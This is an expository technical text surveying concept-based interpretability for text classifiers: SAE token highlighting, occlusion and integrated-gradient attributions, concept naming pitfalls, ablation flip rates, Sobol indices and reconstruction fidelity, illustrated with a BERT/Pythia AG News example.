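A concept activation is a single number, so a method is still needed to choose which tokens to highlight. If the activation is computed from the hidden states of individual tokens, each token has its own value, and the tokens with the highest values are highlighted. If it is computed from one hidden state for the whole text, as in ClassifSAE, the text has only one value, and a further calculation has to trace it back to the tokens. The highlights look alike, but the first method marks tokens where the concept appears, while the second marks tokens that contributed to its activation.

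### Reading the concept at every token

Kerrigan and colleagues take the token-by-token route in their tool, SAEfarer. Their classifier is a BERT model fine-tuned on AG News, which represents each token by 768 numbers at the chosen layer. Their SAE has 6,144 units, of which exactly eight are active at any token. For each concept, the tool shows snippets of the articles that activate it most, centred on the strongest token, with a line under each token whose colour gives the activation there. When the tool needs one number for a whole article, it takes the maximum,

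$$a_j(x) = \max_t \, a_j(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$.

The maximum works well for concepts that a word or two can express. SAEfarer found several, including mentions of two Nintendo consoles, talk of hostages, and the first number in a sports score. But the tool counts an article as activating a concept if even one token activates it weakly. A 50-token article can have 400 unit activations across its tokens, so it could count as an example of several hundred concepts.

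Because 6,144 concepts are too many to look through, SAEfarer ranks them with a confusion matrix, a table that counts articles by true class and predicted class. The user picks a true class and a predicted class, and the tool sorts the concepts by the share of their activating articles that fall in that cell. For errors like the basketball one, the user would pick Sports as the true class and World as the predicted class. This is a sensible way to find concepts that may explain an error, but a concept that activates on only three articles, all of them errors of this kind, would score 100%. The user therefore also needs to check the activation rate, which the tool displays. Kerrigan and colleagues add that the ranking ignores how strongly a concept activates, and that it shows correlations with the predictions, not causes.

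They tried the tool on five PhD students who work on interpretability. After some training, each student spent 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier. The students gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100 and found the rankings helpful. But they wanted to see whole articles, because a snippet often left it unclear what the concept was, or whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE, partly because they had trouble reproducing a concept's behaviour with test sentences. Even a snippet copied from the tool's own examples may not produce the same activations when pasted into the test box.

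Five students are too few to establish how well the tool works for most people, but the snippet problem doesn't depend on the user, because it comes from how transformers such as BERT and Pythia process text. The hidden state at a position starts out representing only the token there and its place in the text. Each layer then mixes in information from other positions, in both directions in BERT and only from earlier tokens in Pythia. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "AFP" in a BERT classifier may contain a good deal of information about "Olympic" and "Lithuania". If a concept is active there, it is present at that position, but it did not necessarily come from the word "AFP".

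Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They collected texts that activate the SAE concepts of a Gemma 2 model and cut each one down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Many concepts no longer activated on their own examples. The team kept a concept only if at least 90% of its shortened examples still activated it and it was common enough to provide 15 examples. These requirements excluded an average of 35% of the concepts in a group of smaller SAEs and 79% in SAEs with a million units. Some were excluded only because they were rare, so the share that failed because of the shortening is lower, but Tian and colleagues describe such failures as common. Gemma's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the missing context must have been more than ten tokens earlier.

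BERT classifiers usually compute the class from the final hidden state of the special token at the start. A concept at the position of "AFP" can influence the class only if a later layer carries its information to that special token. In these classifiers, a concept read at "AFP" after the last layer therefore has no effect on the class, however strongly the token is highlighted.

### Tracing one activation back to the words

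Concepts taken from the special token, or from the last token before the answer, avoid that difficulty because they come from the hidden state that the classifier uses, but their highlights have to be estimated. The most direct way is to remove a word and measure how much the concept activation falls. This idea is older than SAEs; Lee and colleagues cite Kádár and colleagues, who applied it to single neurons.

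Jourdan and colleagues use this form of occlusion in *COCKATIEL*. Let $h(x_i)$ be the hidden state of sentence $i$, and let $w_k$ be the direction of concept $k$ from the factorisation. They compute the concept's activation as

$$u_k(x_i) = \arg\min_{u \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x_i) - u\, w_k \rVert^2 ,$$

then replace word $j$ with a zero, compute the activation again, and take the difference:

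$$\phi(k, i, j) = u_k(x_i) - u_k(x_{i \setminus j}) .$$

If the activation falls from 4 to 1 when "AFP" is removed, the word's score is 3. A negative score means the word lowered the activation. The same calculation works for clauses, and the resulting highlights are coarser but often easier to understand.

Because the hidden state $h$ and $w_k$ have no negative entries, the minimum is at $u_k = w_k^\top h / \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. The score therefore measures how far the hidden state moves along the concept's direction when the word is removed. Each concept is fitted separately, so when two concepts have similar directions, the same word will count toward both.

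Jourdan and colleagues colour each word by its highest-scoring concept, with a darker shade for a higher score. This keeps the picture readable but doesn't show when a word matters to several concepts. The choice of colour can also be arbitrary, because doubling all of a concept's activations and halving the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles that concept's score for every word. Scores are comparable between concepts only after the directions are scaled to a common length.

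Jourdan and colleagues chose occlusion partly because an earlier comparison found it more faithful than several gradient methods, on BERT and on an older type of network. It also needs no access to the layers between the words and the concept. It requires running the lower block once per word, which is manageable for a short news item. Its main weakness is overdetermination, where removing one word changes little because another is enough to activate the concept, so it is worth removing both copies of "AFP" together.

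Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients instead. This method starts from a neutral baseline, moves in $S$ small steps to the real text, and adds up how sensitive the concept activation is to each token along the way. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ (its list of numbers before the first layer) and $e'_t$ is the baseline, the token's score is

$$\phi_t = (e_t - e'_t)^\top \, \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_{e_t}\, a_j\!\left(e' + \tfrac{s}{S}(e - e')\right).$$

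The calculation produces one value for each number in a token's embedding. Le Bail and colleagues sum these values to get one score per token, so positive and negative values can cancel.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that the baseline determines what the attribution measures, which is how the output changes between the baseline and the actual token. The paper uses the embedding of a mask token, which marked missing words throughout its model's training. Models that read from left to right, like Pythia-1B, have no mask token. A zero or padding embedding is an unfamiliar input for them, so part of the score on "AFP" may reflect how Pythia's output changes in response to unfamiliar embeddings.

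In a TopK SAE, a unit's activation jumps from zero to its full value when the unit enters the $K$ strongest, and gradients do not capture this jump. The integrated-gradients scores for a ClassifSAE concept therefore need not add up to the change in its activation. For a short text, occlusion is safer, or at least a good check on the words that integrated gradients highlights.

Zhao and colleagues combine several concepts in one highlight. For BERT, they trace each HI-Concept concept from the special token back to the words with a technique that combines gradients with the model's attention weights (the numbers that govern how much each position takes from the others). This gives every token $t$ a normalised score $s_t(c_i)$ for concept $c_i$. They then take the three concepts most active in the text and add up the token's scores, weighted by each concept's normalised activation $p_i$:

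$$I(x_t) = \sum_{i \in \text{top 3}} p_i(x)\, s_t(c_i) .$$

Suppose the three activations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a token's scores for those concepts are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Its total is $0.54 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.65$. The total doesn't show which concept the token belongs to, so some of the information that concepts were meant to add is lost.

Zhao and colleagues misleadingly call this total the token's impact score. Although HI-Concept's training favours concepts that affect the class probabilities, the formula weights each concept by how active it is, so a very active concept with no effect on the class would count in full.

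Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by showing four people 100 AG News items with the classifier's predictions and asking them to pick up to three words that caused each prediction. The chosen words had an average score of 0.83 with HI-Concept and 0.41 with ConceptSHAP. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method, HI-Concept, selects the right causal words. But the annotators could only guess what had caused each prediction, and they agreed only moderately, so the study measures plausibility. The average also covers only the words the annotators picked, so a method that gave every word a high score would do well.

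In one example, BERT classified a report on the American Olympic basketball "dream team" playing Spain as Sports, although its label was World. HI-Concept highlighted words like "dream team" and "game", while ConceptSHAP highlighted "as expected" and "on thursday". Zhao and colleagues regard the second set as uninformative. Those phrases would be an odd basis for predicting Sports, but classifiers sometimes rely on odd cues, and we cannot tell from the highlights alone which set is closer to what BERT used.

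None of these scores measures an effect on the class, because none depends on the upper block once the concepts are fixed. Swapping the classifier's World and Sports outputs would change its prediction on the basketball report but leave every highlighted word the same.

### Weak activations that still get a highlight

A display that always colours the strongest token will colour one even when the concept is hardly present. Researchers met this problem with convolutional networks, an earlier generation of text classifiers. In these networks, a filter scores every short run of words (an n-gram) in the text. Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's highest score, and the classifier computes the class from these scores. People explained predictions by highlighting the n-grams that produced those scores.

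Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that many of these n-grams are unrelated to what the filter detects. Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest-scoring n-gram, even when every score is low. For example, a filter associated with the negative class selected "looking and offers" from a positive product review.

A threshold for each filter is meant to separate accidental winners from deliberate ones. Each filter is assigned to the class whose score it raises most. Its threshold is the lowest value above which at least 75% of its activations come from texts that the network put in that class. If activations below the threshold are irrelevant, setting them to zero should not reduce accuracy. On a set of film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, including 99.99% of one filter's activations, and accuracy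 rose slightly. This is good evidence that the weak activations contributed little overall, though some individual predictions could change without changing accuracy.

Transformers have largely replaced these networks, but TopK SAEs have a similar problem. SAEfarer's SAE has to activate eight units at every token, including commas and filler words, so some units may activate only to bring the total to eight. Kerrigan and colleagues give two examples of how meaning fades as activation falls. The strongest examples of one concept are all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are about international conflict in general. Another concept responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to space probes, someone being "shuttled" from one place to another, and the "uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this last one to be the aircraft carrier, but the snippet, "like something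 from the uss enterprise" in a Sci/Tech article, is too short to show whether it means the carrier or the ship in Star Trek.

An explanation should therefore show where the activation falls in the concept's usual range. If the basketball report were in the bottom tenth of the texts that activate the World concept, a name based on the top tenth might not fit the report.

### Naming a concept from its strongest examples

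Researchers usually name a concept by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Le Bail and colleagues make a word cloud from the top 500 texts, with larger type for words that are unusually frequent in them, and have GPT-4 suggest two keywords from the top 20. In *COCKATIEL*, people choose the names after looking at the highlighted words, and Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that different people will choose different names.

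The best-known warning about this practice is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran sentences from four collections through a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned, and listed the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about what songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have confidently named the neuron after the pattern there. On average, the neurons examined in the paper had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

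Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the control lists, which contained randomly chosen sentences. So the patterns in the neuron lists were mostly real. But when the team replaced the neuron with a random direction in the space of hidden states, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists. A random direction has no special role in the model, so a coherent list of top examples is very weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

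Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each. Differences between annotators contributed too, because some saw patterns much more readily than others. Some meanings do carry over between collections, since the team found a few directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common in all four.

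They recommend testing a concept on several datasets. For a classifier used only on agency news, a name that holds for agency news may be enough. Relying on that name becomes risky when the classifier is applied to blogs or press releases, or when someone uses the name to make a claim about the model in general. Their random directions could also serve as a simple control that needs only one dataset. If the naming procedure gives equally confident names to random directions, there is little reason to trust its names for the extracted concepts.

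Top examples can also hide part of what a concept responds to. Jacovi and colleagues grouped the n-grams that passed a filter's threshold by which of their words contributed most to the score. One filter for restaurant and business reviews detected phrases like "was super intriguing" in 83% of cases and phrases starting with "go wrong" in the other 17%. In these reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". A short list of the strongest examples could easily miss the smaller group. It would also leave out words that lower a filter's score, which have to be found by looking at near misses. On another filter, "is extremely useful" scored 9.5 and "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" counted heavily against it.

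More recent work finds similar gaps in SAE concepts. Tian and colleagues tested whether a concept activates on all texts that resemble its top examples. For each concept, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the concept. Most concepts did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Blinded human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their concept indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. A token without a highlight may therefore still express the named idea. They also found that including automated descriptions of the concepts in the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate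 them, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Language models now often both name concepts and grade the names, so a mistake shared by both steps can go unnoticed. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds human review. Three language models describe each concept independently, and three automated scores rate the descriptions. The tool recommends concepts for experts to inspect, first representative ones and then those that are hard for its classifiers to label. The experts compare the descriptions with the activating examples and treat agreement among the descriptions and scores as further evidence. The classifiers then extend the experts' judgements to the rest of the set, which had 16,384 concepts in the case study.

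The experts attribute each failure to either the concept or its description. A concept fails if it activates on unrelated texts or if it and another concept split one idea arbitrarily. A description fails if it misses the context that the examples share, such as their topic or tone, or a pattern in the wording, such as a common word ending. The distinction matters because a bad description only needs rewriting, while a bad concept may require a new SAE. The team recognises that agreement between the language models is only a rough guide, since the models may share the same biases.

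In the basketball example, the name "World" may leave out the wording that activates the concept. Three language models that read the concept's top texts might well agree on "international news" and overlook the agency tag in most of them. One could test whether the tag activates the concept by adding "(AFP) AFP" to sports reports that have no tag, and then trying the tag of another agency, such as Reuters. If both tags activate the concept, "news agency copy" would be a better name than "World". If only the AFP tag does, the concept is narrower than news agency copy.

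## Removing a concept to see whether the class changes

Ablation tests whether the World concept helped cause the basketball error by removing the concept from the hidden state and running the rest of the classifier. If the classifier still predicts World, the concept was not necessary for the error, however high its activation.

### The procedure

For one text and one concept $j$, the steps are:

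1. Run the lower block to get the hidden state $h$, and compute the concept activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$.
2. Rebuild the hidden state from all the activations. Call the result $\hat h$.
3. Set $a_j$ to zero, or to its average over many texts, and rebuild again. Call this result $\hat h_{\setminus j}$.
4. Run the upper block $\psi$ on both and compare the class scores.

In an SAE, zeroing a concept subtracts its contribution, giving $\hat h_{\setminus j} = \hat h - a_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the concept's direction. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept rebuild the hidden state with a nonlinear network, $R$, so $R$ must be run again with $a_j = 0$.

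A made-up classifier with two classes and two concepts shows why the test is needed. Its logit for the positive class is

$$s = 0.1\,a_A + 2.0\,a_B - 1.5,$$

and it predicts that class when $s$ is above zero. On one text, concept A has an activation of 5.0 and concept B has 0.8.

| Hidden state | Logit | Probability | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts | 0.6 | 0.65 | Positive |
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.52 | Positive |
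| Without B | −1.0 | 0.27 | Negative |

Concept B adds 1.6 to the logit and A adds only 0.5, and only removing B changes the class. A display that ranks concepts by activation would still put A first, since its activation is about six times as high. In this example, one could work out the effect of removing a concept from the weights. The upper block of a real language model usually has no weights that show this directly, so one has to run the block with the concept removed.

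### Removing a direction without rebuilding the hidden state

A concept vector learned from examples doesn't come with a reconstruction. For this case, Li and colleagues define ablation as finding the hidden state closest to $h$ at which the concept activation is zero:

$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(h') = 0 .$$

If the activation is $a(h) = v^\top h$, the shortest route to zero is straight along $v$, and the solution is

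$$h' = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\, v .$$

For instance, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, then $v^\top h = 4$ and $v^\top v = 2$, so $h' = (1, -1)$, which has an activation of zero. If the activation includes an offset $b$, the numerator becomes $v^\top h + b$.

This projection removes everything along $v$, including the parts of other concepts that point the same way. Suppose concepts A and B have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a hidden state consists only of two units of B. Projecting out A removes one unit along A's direction, which weakens B. Concept A could then appear to affect the class of a text in which it is absent. If an SAE had correctly given A an activation of zero, zeroing A in the SAE would change nothing.

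### Measuring what changed

Le Bail and colleagues use three measures of a concept's effect. The simplest is whether the predicted class flips,

$$\Delta f_j(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max \psi(\hat h) \neq \arg\max \psi(\hat h_{\setminus j})\big],$$

which is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Its average over a set of texts is the flip rate. The total variation distance is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities,

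$$\text{TVD}_j(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|\psi_k(\hat h) - \psi_k(\hat h_{\setminus j})\big| ,$$

and runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the probability moves to other classes). With two classes it is just the change in either probability, so it is 0.12 for concept A in the example and 0.38 for concept B. The third measure is the change in the classifier's accuracy, which can miss a real effect if the ablation corrects as many errors as it introduces.

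Le Bail and colleagues report mainly the flip rate, because all three measures ranked the methods in the same order. The measures can still give different results for a single text. Removing one concept may lower the probability of the World class from 0.99 to 0.60 without flipping the prediction, while removing another lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 and flips it.

Neither the flip rate nor the total variation distance measures the direction of the effect. If removing the World concept turned Sports predictions into World predictions, the flip rate would be high even though the concept had been making World predictions less likely. To support the claim that the concept raises the World score, one also needs the signed change in the World logit or probability.

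Recovery accuracy belongs alongside these measures, but it describes the whole set of concepts:

$$\text{RAcc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal D} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max \psi(h) = \arg\max \psi(\hat h)\big] .$$

Comparing the classes predicted from $h$ and $\hat h$ checks whether $\hat h$ is a suitable starting point for the ablation. If the classes often differ, an ablation that starts from $\hat h$ is an experiment on a different classifier from the one being explained.

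### All texts, or only those where the concept is active

Flip rates depend heavily on which texts go into the average. If a concept is exactly zero on most texts, setting it to zero there does nothing, so

$$\text{flip rate over all texts} = \text{activation rate} \times \text{flip rate where active}.$$

If a concept is active on 2% of texts and removing it changes the predicted class of half of them, the class changes for 1% of all texts. If another concept is active on 80% of texts and removing it changes the class of 2% of those, the class changes for 1.6% of all texts. The second concept seems more important when measured over all texts, but removing the first changes the class far more often where the concept is active (50% against 2%).

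Le Bail and colleagues take this distinction from research on treatments, where the average effect if everyone took a drug can differ from the average effect among the people who did take it. The average over active texts is better for explaining a text that contains the concept, while the average over all texts is better for deciding which concepts matter most to the classifier overall. Neither average establishes the concept's effect on a particular text, so one has to run the ablation on that text to find out.

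The multiplication works only when the concept's activation is set to zero. Replacing the activation with its average also adds a little of the concept to every text that lacked it, which can change the predictions for those texts too.

### Varying all the concepts at once

Removing one concept at a time misses interactions, where a concept's effect depends on which others are present. Total Sobol indices include these interactions. *CRAFT* (2022) used the indices to rank concepts in image classifiers, and Jourdan and colleagues adapted the approach to text in *COCKATIEL*.

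They multiply each concept's activation by its own random number $M_i$ between 0 (concept removed) and 1 (concept unchanged), rebuild the hidden state and record the class score $Y$. They repeat this with many sets of random numbers. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} ,$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is how much the score still varies, on average, when everything except concept $i$ is held fixed. One can estimate it from pairs of runs that differ only in $M_i$, by averaging half the squared difference between their scores.

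In the two-concept example, the logit becomes $0.5M_A + 1.6M_B - 1.5$. If both random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, their variances are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$S_{T_A} = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 0.09, \qquad S_{T_B} \approx 0.91 .$$

The two indices add up to 1 because the concepts do not interact in this formula. When concepts interact, each of their indices includes the effect of the interaction, so the total exceeds 1.

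Jourdan and colleagues checked their ranking on a RoBERTa model that classifies IMDB film reviews. They removed concepts one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The class score fell faster than when they removed concepts in random order, and much faster than in reverse order, so the ranking contains information about the model. But the ranking and the check both work by shrinking concepts towards zero, so any distortion this causes would affect both.

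### Concepts that predict the class without affecting it

Ablation became a standard test partly because concepts that reproduced a classifier's predictions very well often had little effect when removed one at a time. In their 2023 experiments on AG News with BERT, Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The concepts had a recovery accuracy of 99.79%, but removing one changed it by an average of 0.01 percentage points.

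HI-Concept was their answer, with its training loss that rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. They also trained versions of it with one loss left out. (The caption of their results table mentions IMDB, but the text and the figures match AG News.)

| Version of HI-Concept | Recovery accuracy | Average change in recovery accuracy when one concept is removed |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 99.90% | 10.54% |
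| Without the causality loss | 99.92% | 2.95% |
| Without the loss for matching predictions | 68.00% | 17.41% |

Without the causality loss, the concepts reproduce the predictions just as well but have less than a third of the effect, so we can't use recovery accuracy to judge whether single concepts matter. A large effect can also be misleading. The version in the bottom row has the largest effect in the table, but its reconstruction changes the predicted class on about a third of texts before anyone removes a concept. Zhao and colleagues rightly say that its results cannot be trusted.

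The same pattern appears in image classifiers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) presents a factorisation that uses language to guide which concepts it finds. Removing that guidance left accuracy unchanged but lowered the score on a concept-deletion test from 0.902 to 0.507 (higher is better).

### A comparison of five methods

In the broadest comparison for text, Le Bail and colleagues tested five methods on seven language models and four datasets (AG News, IMDB, and two collections of tweets labelled for offensive language and for sentiment), always with 20 concepts. The fixed number matters because Zhao and colleagues found that prediction changes were usually largest when there were about as many concepts as classes. The table gives averages over the four datasets for BERT and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with flip rates calculated only over texts where the removed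 concept is active.

| Method | BERT: recovery accuracy | BERT: flip rate | Llama: recovery accuracy | Llama: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 89.2% | 2.4% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 98.3% | 7.3% |
| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 88.9% | 16.0% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 96.4% | 17.6% |

The gap between the two measures is clearest for ICA. Its components recover over 99% of BERT's predictions, but removing one flips only about 2.5% of them. The comparison is a little unfair to ICA because its components are active on every text, so its flip rate also includes texts where the removed component is weak. The components also average zero, so zeroing one replaces it with its average, which is often a milder change than zeroing an SAE concept.

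HI-Concept has the highest flip rate on six of the seven models and comes third on Llama. Le Bail and colleagues note that this is expected because its training objective includes a stand-in for the flip rate. Its flip rate ranges from 0.5% for Llama on IMDB to 81% for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on AG News. The 81% is hard to take at face value because an average text had around five active concepts (each was active on about 26% of the texts), and removing any one of them would usually have changed the class. A likelier explanation is that the training objective led $R$ to produce a very different hidden state whenever a concept is missing. The effect would then be real for the reconstruction but weak evidence of how DeBERTa works.

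ClassifSAE's flip rates are less vulnerable to this objection because its training doesn't measure the effect of removing a concept. They are also steadier, averaging between 10% and 18% for each of the seven models. For the basketball classifier (Pythia-1B on AG News), ClassifSAE has the highest flip rate at 22.1%, followed by HI-Concept at 20.5% and ConceptSHAP at 13.3%. The ordinary SAE and ICA stay below 3%.

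Even so, removing a ClassifSAE concept leaves the predicted class unchanged on nearly four in five of the texts where the concept is active, which is a reason for caution about the AFP story. Le Bail and colleagues do not report the World concept's flip rate, which could be well above or below the average. A misclassified report may also be closer than most to the boundary between two classes.

### When the reconstruction is not the original

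Each of these effects is a difference between two reconstructions, so reconstruction error isn't counted as part of the concept's effect. But the original hidden state might respond differently. Suppose World leads Sports by 2 logits in the original and by only 0.3 in the reconstruction. Removing a concept that contributes 0.5 to this lead would change the class predicted from the reconstruction but not from the original.

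Poor reconstruction may explain part of the ordinary SAE's flip rate on Llama. The flip rate averages 16.0% and is highest, at 28.8%, on the tweets labelled for sentiment, where recovery accuracy is lowest, at 70.5%. On IMDB, where recovery accuracy is 98.1%, the flip rate is 6.2%. The datasets differ in other ways, so poor reconstruction may not be the cause.

An explanation can have high recovery accuracy and still give class probabilities far from the model's. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) studied explanations of image classifiers at the final layer. They computed each class score as a sum of concept activations, weighted by the explanation's importance scores, and compared the results with the model's output. For one factorisation method, ICE, the sum picked the same top class as the model for 98.9% of images, but the total variation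 distance between the two sets of probabilities averaged 0.628. If the model gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the explanation gives it 0.36, that can still be the highest of 101 classes.

The SAE did best, with 99.2% agreement and a distance of 0.195. These figures come from images and a deliberately simple formula, so they don't estimate the error in ClassifSAE's reconstructions. The lesson about measurement still applies, and reporting the total variation distance between $\psi(h)$ and $\psi(\hat h)$ alongside recovery accuracy takes almost no extra work.

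The risk also depends on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced hidden states in Llama-3-8B with SAE reconstructions and compared its next-token predictions with those of the original model. The most likely token was the same in 0.8% of cases at layer 4 and in 67% at layer 30, near the end of the model. In one test prompt, no musician is completely silent on stage, so Mira, a violinist, is "not completely", and the model should continue with "silent". It predicted an exclamation mark with the reconstruction at layer 12 and "silent" with the one at layer 24.

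Reconstructions in the early layers were less accurate to begin with, and the many layers that followed amplified the errors. GPT-2 Small showed much weaker differences between layers, so the pattern is not general. The team also limited every SAE to its 64 strongest units, even if it had not been trained that way, which may have made some reconstructions worse. Picking the right token out of roughly 128,000 is also much harder than picking one of four news classes. Still, the results are a strong reason to measure recovery accuracy at the layer one uses, especially if it is an early one.

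One can avoid part of the problem by subtracting the concept from the original hidden state:

$$h_{\setminus j} = h - a_j d_j .$$

This keeps whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so the comparison starts from the classifier's real prediction. For ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, adding the difference $h - \hat h$ to both reconstructions does the same. Part of the concept may still be in that difference, in which case the ablation would underestimate the concept's effect. For the basketball report, one should at least confirm that the classifier also predicts World from the reconstruction. A recovery accuracy of 99.4% makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, because borderline predictions are the easiest to change.

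### What to put in the concept's place

Kumar and Ahuja avoid ablation altogether for a more basic reason, arguing that it is unclear how to delete a concept. The replacement value would have to remove the concept completely without disturbing any other, and nobody has shown that zero does this. The altered hidden state may also be unlike any that real inputs produce, and a complex classifier can behave unpredictably on such states. They cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness in explanations based on altered inputs by changing a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on features it should not have used.

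The size of the problem depends on what one removes. Much of the evidence comes from work on a model's own components, such as attention heads, which add their output to a running total that later layers read. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. Replacing the output with its average over a reference set causes less disruption. In that study, zeroing required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

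Zero is a more natural value for an SAE concept, because most concepts are zero on most texts. But setting a concept to zero can still produce an unnatural combination of activations. For example, if the "match statistics" concept is set to zero for a report full of match statistics, the resulting activations may not correspond to any text that someone would write.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing an activation with either its average or its value on another input, because both keep the model closer to its usual activations. However, these replacements remove only the information that varies between texts. If every item in the reference set came from AFP, a concept for agency copy would have about the same value in all of them, and replacing it with the average would do almost nothing even if the classifier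 depended on it.

Zeroing a concept's activation and replacing it with its average can give different results. In the two-concept example, zeroing B flips the class. If B's average activation is 0.6, replacing its 0.8 with this average lowers the logit only to 0.2, a probability of 0.55, and the class stays the same. Zeroing tests what the classifier would predict if B were absent, while using the average tests what it would predict if B's activation were typical.

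*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes choosing the constant that damages the model's performance least. For a concept in a classifier, one version would be

$$c_j^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(\psi(\hat h \text{ with } a_j = c),\, \psi(\hat h)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two predictions. Any constant removes all information about how the concept varies from text to text, so if another constant causes more damage, the extra damage comes from the replacement value. This gives a conservative estimate of how much the classifier needs the concept. For a single concept it is a search over one number, and a coarse grid would do. Anyone who wants to explain a single prediction could simply try zero, the average and a few values from other texts. A flip that occurs with all of them is much better evidence than one that occurs only at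 zero.

### Concepts that back each other up

Ablation can also miss overdetermined causes, where the remaining concepts are enough to keep the class the same. Suppose two concepts each add 2 to a logit whose bias is −1, giving a logit of 3. Removing either concept lowers the logit to 1, which leaves the class unchanged, but removing both lowers it to −1 and flips the class.

On IMDB, ConceptSHAP's concepts recover over 99% of the predictions of DeBERTa, Pythia-410M and GPT-J, but the average flip rate when one concept is removed is 0.00% for all three models. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the concepts must contain the information that separates the classes. If removing any one concept never changes the predicted class, several concepts must contain that information.

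Le Bail and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap by removing several concepts at once. For Pythia-1B on AG News, they removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the concepts assigned to one class. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell further and more steadily at each step than with the other methods. With the ordinary SAE, it fell little at first, but had fallen as far as with ClassifSAE once all of a class's concepts were removed. Removing everything associated with a class should reduce accuracy, but the small initial drop suggests that the remaining SAE concepts compensated for the removed ones. The ordinary SAE's flip rate of 2.9% on this classifier therefore probably understates how much its concepts matter as a group.

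Total Sobol indices can detect such pairs without anyone having to guess which concepts to remove together. Switch each of the two concepts in the example on or off with equal probability, and let $Y$ be 1 if the class is positive and 0 if not. $Y$ is 0 only when both are off, so its variance is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. Switching one concept matters only when the other is off, which is half the time, and $Y$ then has a variance of $\tfrac14$. The index is therefore

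$$S_T = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14}{\tfrac{3}{16}} = \tfrac23$$

for both concepts, where single ablations would have given zero. The price is that most of the random combinations are even less like real hidden states than those with just one concept missing.

### Which measures give repeatable results

A measure of a concept's effect on the output is of little use if its scores change with the choice of test texts. Li and colleagues checked several such measures by scoring 100 neurons and 100 SAE concepts from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on different batches of text. They set the threshold at 0.9 on a standard index of consistency, which is high when the same concepts score high on every batch. All the ablation measures passed, whether they recorded the change in the model's loss, in the whole output distribution or in the logit of one token. The only effect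 measure that failed recorded the change in loss after a tiny shift along the concept's direction instead of a full ablation.

Although the effect measures are consistent, they agree only partly with each other. Their correlations averaged about 0.5 on Kendall's tau, which means that two measures put a pair of concepts in the same order about 75% of the time. A concept can therefore rank high by its effect on the overall distribution and lower by its effect on the predicted token, so authors should always state which measure they used to rank concepts. The effect measures correlated even less with measures of how understandable a concept is, between 0.0 and 0.3, so a concept that is easy to understand is not much more likely to be influential.

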